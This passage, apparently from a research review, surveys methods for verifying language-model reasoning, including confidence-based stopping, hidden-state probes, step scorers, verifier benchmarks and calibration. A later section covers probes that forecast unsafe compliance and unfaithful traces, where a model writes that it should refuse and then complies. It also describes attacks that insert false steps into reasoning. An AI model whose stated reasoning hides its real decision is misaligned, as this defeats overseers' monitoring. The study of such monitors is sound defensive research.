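*VeryTrace*'s gain in planning is convincing, but its 3.3-point lead over chain-of-verification on AIME comes from a single problem. *VeryTrace* also greatly improved a weaker Llama model, but the stronger Qwen model did the translating and judging in that test, so some of the gain may come from Qwen's help.

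Programs could check only 2.8% of the calculation steps in the family questions, compared with 80.7% on AIME, and a language model judged the rest. When the researchers replaced all the mechanical checks with a language model, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems, but rose by one point on the smallest planning problems.

The final verdict can still be wrong after a trace is translated into a formal language. On the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, *VeryTrace* accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. A program can recalculate an expression perfectly but can't detect whether the translator wrote down the right one.

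### Whether models act on correct feedback

Even correct feedback helps only if the model acts on it. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) concluded that models could use reliable feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully they use it. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, answered questions from nine datasets. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had access to the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full solution, but a filter hid the final answer from the model being tested. That model then tried again, up to ten times.

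After ten rounds of detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of AIME 2024 problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and the models stayed below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell short by 15–25%.

A language model then classified the problems that the two Claude versions never solved, using the full record of attempts. On four sets of questions, it attributed 62.8–100% of these failures to the solver failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figures come from small numbers of failures, such as those left over from AIME's 30 problems, so they are less informative than they look.

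On multiple-choice questions, a model could succeed by never repeating a rejected option, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two. Jiang and colleagues tried sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed, which helped but did not fully solve the problem. They found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, or how familiar its subject was. Different models also resisted feedback on different questions.

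These models date from early 2025 and received feedback after a complete answer. In the 2026 experiments with *interwhen*, newer models received feedback partway through and used it more readily. Bhat and colleagues took saved maze traces and made the model answer immediately before or after the first piece of feedback. The average probability of the correct option was 0.40 before the feedback and 0.88 after it. On the map questions, the average rise across all pieces of feedback was only 8 percentage points. The maze figure may also include cases where the feedback revealed the answer.

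As further evidence, 203 of the 281 maze traces that received feedback needed it only once. This may be because *interwhen* points to a specific violation and discards the text written after the fork, while the solvers in *Feedback Friction* saw all their earlier wrong answers on each new attempt. No experiment has compared the two arrangements on the same problems. Some resistance remained even in the mazes, where 24 traces received a fifth correction, the most the system allows.

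## Signals read from the model while it is thinking

For each token it writes, a generator computes a hidden state and a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Both contain information about how the reasoning is going. A verifier can use them with very little extra computation because the generator already produces them, and no second language model has to read the trace. The verifier does need access to the generator's internals, which outsiders often lack for closed models.

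### Confidence in the next token

A model that gives nearly all its probability to one token is sure of what to write next. The usual measure of this is entropy, where P(j) is the probability of token j and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

H = −Σ P(j) × log P(j)

Low entropy means high certainty. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a related measure that covers only the k most likely tokens:

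C = −(1/k) × [log P(1) + … + log P(k)]

A high C means high certainty. When the top token has almost all the probability, the logarithms of the other tokens' probabilities are large negative numbers. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, C is 3.46 and the entropy is 0.17. If each has a probability of 0.25, both are 1.39.

Averaging C over a whole trace can hide a short breakdown, and the average is available only when the trace is finished. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, therefore averages C over the latest 2,048 tokens and judges a trace by its least confident stretch. It handles each problem as follows:

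1. The generator completes 16 traces, and DeepConf records the lowest confidence in each.
2. DeepConf sets a threshold that the most confident of these traces would pass. The strict version passes the top 10% and the lenient version the top 90%.
3. The generator starts further traces, and DeepConf stops any trace whose confidence falls below the threshold.
4. The remaining traces vote on the answer, with more weight for confident ones. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight or after 512 traces.

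The table gives accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with the saving in tokens compared with a plain vote of 512 traces.

| Model and competition | Plain vote | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% (saves 59.0%) | 92.5% (saves 77.9%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (saves 23.5%) | 77.6% (saves 64.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% (saves 37.1%) | 92.4% (saves 55.7%) |
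| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (saves 56.0%) | 97.9% (saves 84.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (saves 32.0%) | 92.0% (saves 76.2%) |

Some of the token savings come from ending the vote once it is settled, which a plain vote could also do. Even with the largest saving in the table, GPT-OSS-120B used about 1.6 million tokens per problem. The strict version sometimes lowers accuracy, probably because models can be highly confident in wrong reasoning, which Fu and colleagues name as a key limitation.

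### Asking for the answer early

Another way to see how far the reasoning has progressed is to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. If it gives the same answer at several points, further reasoning probably won't change it. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes two methods of this kind. ES-CoT asks for an answer at intervals and stops when the answers converge. HALT-CoT stops when the entropy over possible answers is low. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, HALT-CoT reduced token use by 15–30% and lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points.

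Both methods detect that the model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the remainder problem used earlier, a generator that never rechecks its faulty division would give the same wrong answer, 2, every time.

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can detect the model's final answer without interrupting its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answers and with a monitor that reads the trace, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could, especially on easy recall questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Using the probe to decide when to stop reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

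### Training a probe to recognise a right answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. The procedure was:

1. Collect traces for up to 1,000 problems and divide each one where the model changes course, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively".
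2. Have another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the intermediate answer in each part and compare it with the true answer. Merge any part that has no answer with a neighbour that has one.
3. Record the generator's last-layer hidden state, e, at the final token of each part.
4. Train the probe to predict from e whether the answer is correct.
5. During generation, run the probe at each intermediate answer. If its score exceeds a threshold, stop and return that answer. Otherwise let the model continue.

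The simplest form of the probe computes p = σ(w · e + b), where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Some of the probes had one small extra layer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the generator in the remainder problem first arrives at 2. The probe gives this answer 0.30, so the generator continues, rechecks the division and arrives at 4. If the probe gives that answer 0.93, generation stops, and the generator doesn't spend more tokens checking the result again. (These scores are invented.)

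The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on logic questions. A probe trained on GSM8K also worked on MATH (0.80) but hardly at all on the logic questions (0.56). On AIME problems, the MATH probe ranked answers fairly well (0.76), but its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average. A threshold chosen on one set of problems may therefore be wrong for another.

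Before the model had written its next intermediate answer, the probes could also predict whether that answer would be correct. Their accuracy was 79% at best, but 14 points lower a tenth of the way towards the answer and 10 points lower halfway.

In the stopping test on MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% without stopping. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about 5 points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe may partly be recognising memorised answers. It also notes that Zhang and colleagues excluded unfinished traces from parts of their analysis.

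### Good reasoning or an easy problem

David tested how soon a probe can predict success, using 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. The probe read the hidden states of the last four tokens at various points in the trace. After only four tokens of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.84. The best combination of entropy and trace length reached 0.59.

Four tokens are too few to contain any mathematics, so the probe may have been detecting which problems were hard. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones alone, but problems in the same group still differ in difficulty. David also cut off every trace at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted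 which problems had short solutions.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why such tests cannot settle the matter. AUROC compares correct attempts with incorrect ones, and some of these pairs come from the same problem and some from different problems. If λ is the share from the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems)

With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is 0 and the result doesn't show what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. A predictor that uses only the problem always scores 0.5 within problems, because it rates every attempt at a problem the same.

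A problem's difficulty alone can predict well whether a model's solution is correct. Bulut predicted the correctness of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from the results of other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. The predictor did not use the solution itself and had an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut then rebuilt David's probe for a 7-billion-parameter model, using 256 recorded attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Across problems, the probe scored 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's figure. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, it scored 0.496 at telling right from wrong attempts at the same problem, and it stayed at chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. A new probe trained on differences within problems did little better, peaking at 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of its signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were much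 shorter because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found more within-problem information in a different setting. The generator was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times, and the questions were synthetic logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

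| Test | Tokens read | AUROC across problems | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| David, MATH | 4 | 0.84 | Not measured |
| Bulut, MATH | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Kirin, logic puzzles | 48 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kirin, GSM8K | 96 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The within-problem result on logic puzzles is based on 73 pairs of answers, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.83. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the correct answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, but in only 52% of the others. The probe had probably learned to detect when a model rushes to an answer. The GSM8K result could be due to chance.

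*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that signals of correctness weaken substantially when comparing attempts at the same question. Together, these results suggest that early probes mostly measure how difficult a question is, although Bulut and Kirin both used small models. Bulut expects the same controls to shrink Zhang and colleagues' results but has not tested this. Zhang and colleagues' probes read the hidden state at an intermediate answer, when there is more to judge than after four tokens.

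DeepConf is less open to this objection because it sets a new threshold for each problem and compares only attempts at that problem. Easy problems therefore cannot explain why its strict version beats a plain vote by 7.8 points on HMMT. Confidence over thousands of tokens seems to contain information about the attempt itself that the opening tokens mostly lack.

A signal that predicts errors does not necessarily help the model avoid them. Kirin pushed the generator's hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with correct answers, but the generator's answers did not improve. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a similar push did not consistently raise accuracy in two other models.

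### Finding wrong steps with a probe

The probes described so far predict whether an answer will be right. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a probe to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct, which process reward models (PRMs) do by reading the text. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the larger PRMs in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion. It takes the generator's hidden states from every layer, processes them with a few small transformer layers, averages over the tokens in a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. A second version uses attention weights and next-token scores instead of hidden states.

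For training, the generator wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, and a language model that was given the correct answer labelled every step. The labels came from DeepSeek-R1 in one version of the experiment and from the generator itself in the other. Training did not change the generator's parameters.

The table compares methods of detecting Qwen3-8B's wrong steps. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a method can find most of the wrong steps without flagging many correct ones. The score for random guessing is roughly the share of steps that are wrong, so it differs between columns.

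| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, labels from the generator | 0.498 | 0.667 |

ReProbe nearly matched the best PRM in math and beat it in the other subjects, although it was trained only on math problems. Token probabilities alone were only slightly better than guessing. ReProbe and PRMs also seem to detect different errors, since combining ReProbe's score with that of a PRM trained on human labels gave a result of 0.613 on MATH, compared with 0.586 for the PRM alone.

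These scores compare steps from different problems, so they may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty. Choosing among solutions to the same problem avoids this, but the gains were small. A single attempt by Qwen3-8B was right 59.8% of the time on average across eight datasets. Choosing solutions with this version of ReProbe raised that to 62.3%, and the best PRMs raised it to 61.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%. ReProbe had a larger lead over the PRMs when it was used to choose steps during beam search, with an average accuracy of 73.2% compared with 71.6% for the better of two PRMs.

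ReProbe's advantage is less clear for models that think at length before answering. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, ReProbe was worse than the best PRM at detecting wrong steps in mathematics (0.631 compared with 0.748) and slightly better in the other subjects (0.558 compared with 0.532). Using ReProbe to choose among ten solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave an average accuracy of 60.6%, the same as choosing by token probability.

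The probe runs 2.6 to 25 times as fast as the process reward models but works only with the generator it was trained on. Fadeeva and colleagues later trained two ReProbes for the same generator, one to estimate whether a step is correct and one to estimate the probability that the reasoning so far will lead to a correct answer.

### Forecasting an unsafe answer

A reasoning model that receives a harmful request may discuss it at length before answering. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict from this reasoning whether the model would refuse or comply. They studied open models that had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them on mathematics and science.

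The probe reads the last-layer hidden state at the end of a sentence. To get training data, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer from that point, and had an automatic judge label the answer safe or unsafe. They compared the probe with several monitors that read the text, including classifiers built to detect harmful content. The table gives F1 for predicting a safe answer on three sets of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model and short traces. F1 combines the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe with the share of safe answers that were predicted to be safe.

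| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Classifier of harmful content | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the trace. For two other models, the probe's lead was smaller, and a text classifier had a higher area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold.

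The forecast improves steadily as the model reasons. The probe's F1 was about 50 before it had seen any reasoning and 75–80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable forecast requires about half the trace. The starting value suggests that the model is more likely to refuse some requests than others, which raises the same problem as difficulty does in mathematics. The rise after that is better evidence that the probe responds to the reasoning.

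### When the text does not show the decision

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the model writes in its trace that the request is illegal and that it should not respond, then complies. Researchers call a trace unfaithful when it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can lead a text monitor to approve reasoning that ends in a harmful answer, or to raise an alarm when the model was going to refuse. The early answers in *Reasoning Theater* show a milder form of the problem, in which the model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if the question were open.

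If a text monitor finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the answer will be safe. Monitoring hidden states as well can help, but a probe detects only what its training labels covered, and its output includes no reasons that a person could check.

A probe may outperform a text monitor because the monitor misses information that is in the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests for hidden information by comparing a probe with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. But in Kirin's first set of logic puzzles, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.641 across questions, while the probe reached 0.758 and a fine-tuned language model that read the same text reached 0.770. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed how the answers were labelled, so the comparison is fragile. On the second set, the fine-tuned model nearly matched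 the probe within questions, at 0.72 compared with 0.74.

Text monitors work better when the fault is in the text. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each reasoning step as the generator writes it and interrupts at the first unsafe one. A step is "unsafe" if the reasoning has gone wrong, for example by misreading the task, making an invalid inference or rechecking the same sum endlessly. These faults can be the model's own mistakes or the work of attackers, who may insert false steps to change the answer or trigger endless reasoning to waste computation.

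The monitor is an ordinary language model prompted with descriptions of six kinds of fault and an instruction not to flag normal exploration. It located the start of unsafe reasoning with 92% accuracy, more than 17 points better than existing checkers, and let about 98% of valid traces run without interruption. Attempts to change the answer succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat harmful content as a separate problem, so their monitor is not meant to stop sound reasoning that leads to a dangerous answer.

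## Measuring how accurate the feedback is

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy by running it on solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes. The result depends heavily on who wrote the solutions, how long they are and how the benchmark turns verdicts into a score, so a verifier can rank first on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

### Finding the first error

Developers of step scorers usually report results on *ProcessBench*, which the Qwen team published in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to school, competition and olympiad problems. For each solution, the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none.

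The F1 score quoted in earlier sections is the harmonic mean of a, the share of first errors found, and b, the share of correct solutions accepted:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that finds 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72, usually reported as 72. The ordinary average would be 75. F1 and the average differ most for one-sided verifiers. A verifier that accepts every solution finds none of the errors, so its accuracies of 0% and 100% average 50%, but its F1 is 0.

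Three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution alongside a reference solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts and discarded the solution unless three agreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge. Even among solutions with correct answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

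In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, but both models are now obsolete. The scores from 2026 come mostly from small models. In May, Zhou and colleagues' steering method raised Qwen3-8B's score to 72.3, just above the larger Qwen3-14B's 71.6. In June, Zhong and colleagues reported error rates on the grade-school part that correspond to an F1 of about 89. *Reasoning Jury*, which tested frontier models in August, omitted the benchmark because the benchmark's solutions are short, averaging five to nine steps.

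### Planted errors

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plant particular kinds of error in correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories. Its score combines performance on right and wrong steps, and random guessing earns 50. The table compares a large open scorer with people.

| Category | What the verifier must do | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
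|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Flag steps that add nothing | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | Flag reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Factual soundness | Flag claims that contradict known facts | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | Flag steps that contradict other steps | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | Flag rules that hold elsewhere but not here | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Confidence | Flag false claims made with great confidence | 78.6 | 86.1 |
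| Missing conditions | Flag steps that lack a necessary premise | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception | Flag subtly altered statements that look right | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Multiple solutions | Accept different correct solutions | 99.4 | 96.2 |

The scorer did no better than chance on redundancy, probably because a redundant step is usually true even though it makes no progress.

The best models overall, o1-mini and an early Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. These results date from January 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the problems found over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable, but they did not test whether the errors were typical.

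### Long traces with backtracking

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which was built from 1,236 traces by early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, each dealing with one subtask. Annotators then marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it worked. About 68% of the reflections did not work, and 27% of the sections were redundant.

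A verifier must find every wrong section. It is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sections that it flags). *ProcessBench* calculates F1 differently, so the scores are not comparable. The best model in February 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8, and the best process reward model scored 29.2. Judges found calculation errors more easily than errors of strategy, and they were less accurate on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000. Process reward models, which scored one section after another, were less accurate than judges, but their accuracy stayed steady as length increased.

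Models were less accurate at judging their own reasoning traces than at judging those of other models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces, which is a reason not to use a model to verify its own reasoning.

### Proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (October 2025) contains 200 solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions without tools. More than three quarters of these answer open-ended questions, where a verifier can't rely on recognising the right final answer.

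Annotators marked 1,080 of the solutions' 1,860 steps (58%) as correct. They graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, built on an earlier mistake, or used a result without stating and justifying it properly. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The benchmark sets three tasks: judging every step, judging whether the whole solution is correct, and naming the first error. All three use the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect cases as the score. The table gives results for 6 of the 29 original verifiers.

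| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak verifiers failed because they approved almost every step. Longer thinking raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning effort to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among 4 to 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not meaningfully improve its score.

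The researchers also found that models judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly, and took this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the accuracy of a verifier that approved every step would equal the share of steps that were correct, so the finding shows only that these models did better than they would have by approving every step.

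The most recent scores, from *Reasoning Jury* in August 2026, show little progress on judging every step. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's own prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With a prompt that asks for a list of defects instead, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro because of the prompt. The gpt-oss-120B model, which had scored 74.6, also fell below 69.5 with the new prompt. However, a jury of three copies of it, with a moderator to combine their verdicts, beat the Claude and Gemini models by up to 12 points at 8–16% of the cost of Opus 4.6.

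A verifier may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores verifiers on complete proofs, first by the verdict alone and then by whether their explanation and location of the error also match those of experts. The stricter standard lowered the average score by 9.0 points, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 65.1.

### How far a score carries over

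The next table gives the scores of five older verifiers on the four benchmarks. The columns use different measures, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Verifier | *ProcessBench* | *PRMBench* | DeltaBench | *Hard2Verify*, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | 19.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 30.9 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not tested | 67.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
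| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

o1-mini scored well above GPT-4o on short solutions but well below it on long traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score on the same first-error task fell by more than half when the solutions came from frontier models working on olympiad problems. Good results on short solutions are therefore poor evidence of accuracy on long or difficult reasoning.

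A change of subject seems to matter less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, which was trained on mathematics, had F1 scores of 29.6 on DeltaBench's mathematics, 23.8 on programming, 31.1 on science and 34.2 on general reasoning. It did poorly even on the long mathematical traces, so unfamiliar subjects can't be the main reason for its low overall score. The comparison between subjects is rough because F1 also depends on how many sections are wrong in each one.

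Benchmarks also contain far more errors than a good generator makes. On *Hard2Verify*, where 42% of the steps are wrong, Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong, which implies that it flagged about 10% of the correct steps. If only 5% of a generator's steps were wrong, the same rates would give about 31 real errors and 96 false alarms per 1,000 steps, so three quarters of the interruptions would be mistaken. Opus 4.6 might raise fewer false alarms on easier material, but one couldn't tell from an F1 score alone.

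### Reading the whole solution or only the prefix

Feedback during generation must assess a prefix of the solution, while judges in these benchmarks usually read the finished solution. This makes no difference to a scorer that reads once from left to right, but the later text could make judges that write out their reasoning more or less accurate.

A judge that reads the whole solution may find a missing justification in a later line, or spot an earlier mistake because it leads to an absurd result. But a plausible final answer can make the judge too lenient, and a long text is harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of text per check. A language model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately. On *Hard2Verify*, this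 method and an ordinary judge both found about 90% of the errors when a step counted as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, which are much longer, it also found substantially more of the errors than the ordinary judge.

None of the four benchmarks compares the same judge with and without the later steps. Barkallah and colleagues came closest when they graded each original step once with the full solution in view and once in isolation, but neither condition matches a prefix, which includes everything before the step and nothing after it. Researchers could easily test this directly on existing labels by cutting each solution after the step in question and counting how often the judge changes its verdict.

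Wang and colleagues' monitor was 92% accurate, which shows that a judge can find many errors from prefixes alone. The monitor did better on calculation errors (95%) than on logical fallacies (77%). But attacks had produced 400 of the 600 test traces, and the researchers did not test the same judge on complete traces.

### What a score of 0.8 should mean

All these benchmarks turn a verifier's output into a yes or a no. Many scorers output a number between 0 and 1, which developers often read as a probability of success. A scorer is calibrated if that reading is right. For example, the generator should reach the correct answer from 80% of the prefixes that a calibrated scorer rates 0.8.

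A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group prefixes with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If prefixes that score around 0.8 succeed half the time, their gap is 0.3. A scorer can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell a good prefix from a bad one, for example if it gives every prefix the overall success rate.

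*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with the success rates of rollouts from six generators. The scores were usually too high, especially on hard problems and with weak generators. The table gives the calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for three of the generators, before and after a correction.

| Generator | MATH-500, before | After | AIME 2024–25, before | After |
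|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Much of the original error probably arises because the Qwen scorer was trained mainly to judge whether steps are correct, not to estimate the probability of success. It also has no information about which generator will continue the reasoning.

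The correction starts with 500 training problems. The researchers sample rollouts from each prefix to estimate its success rate, then replace the scorer's output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of that rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. For quantile β, predicted value r and observed rate p, the loss is

β × (p − r) if p is above r, and (1 − β) × (r − p) if p is below r

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Training therefore pushes r down to a value that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

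The correction reduced the calibration error in every row of the table. The lowest error was for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so a scorer that always output 0 would be almost as well calibrated. Simpler corrections that rescale all scores in the same way did worse, particularly on AIME.

Calibration is unnecessary for picking the best of several candidates, because only their order matters. It becomes important when the score determines how much computation to spend. To have probability C of at least one correct solution when each attempt succeeds with probability p, a generator needs about

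N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 3 attempts if p is 0.8 and 44 if p is 0.1. If a scorer reports 0.8 when the truth is 0.1, the generator stops after 3 attempts and has only a 27% chance of having found a correct solution.

Park and colleagues saw this failure on MATH-500 with a limit of 64 attempts per problem. The uncorrected scores led to about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when it always used all 64. With the corrected 10% quantile, it reached 46.2% using 64% of the attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.7% using 23% of the attempts, compared with 85.4% using all 64. On AIME, the method saved less than a tenth of the attempts because nearly every problem was hard for these models.

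BetaPRM has a similar aim and learns a reliability value along with the score. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the quantile method requires developers to choose the quantiles in advance and fits each one separately. The paper proposes learning the whole distribution instead. Calibration can also fail over time, as it did for the coding-agent judge whose scores rose with the length of the run.

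### Why accuracy and usefulness come apart

Song and colleagues used seven process reward models to choose among eight solutions and found essentially no correlation (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1) between how often a model chose correctly and its benchmark score. *Math-Shepherd*'s model had the lowest benchmark score, 47.0, but chose correctly 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a Qwen model that scored 65.5. However, all seven models chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, and differences that small may be mostly noise.

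The Qwen team argued that when a scorer is used to select solutions, missing flawed steps in those with right answers does no harm. A scorer can also be far too lenient and still rank solutions well. Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. It would be a poor check on individual steps, but it could still choose well among solutions if it scored wrong steps at least slightly lower than right ones. The same may be true of Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised scorer.

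Training can depend on yet another ability, judging whether the whole solution is correct. This may be why the judge that explained its verdicts in Rahman and colleagues' experiments trained a better generator despite its lower F1. The reward used only the judge's verdict on the whole solution, which can be right even if the judge names the wrong step.

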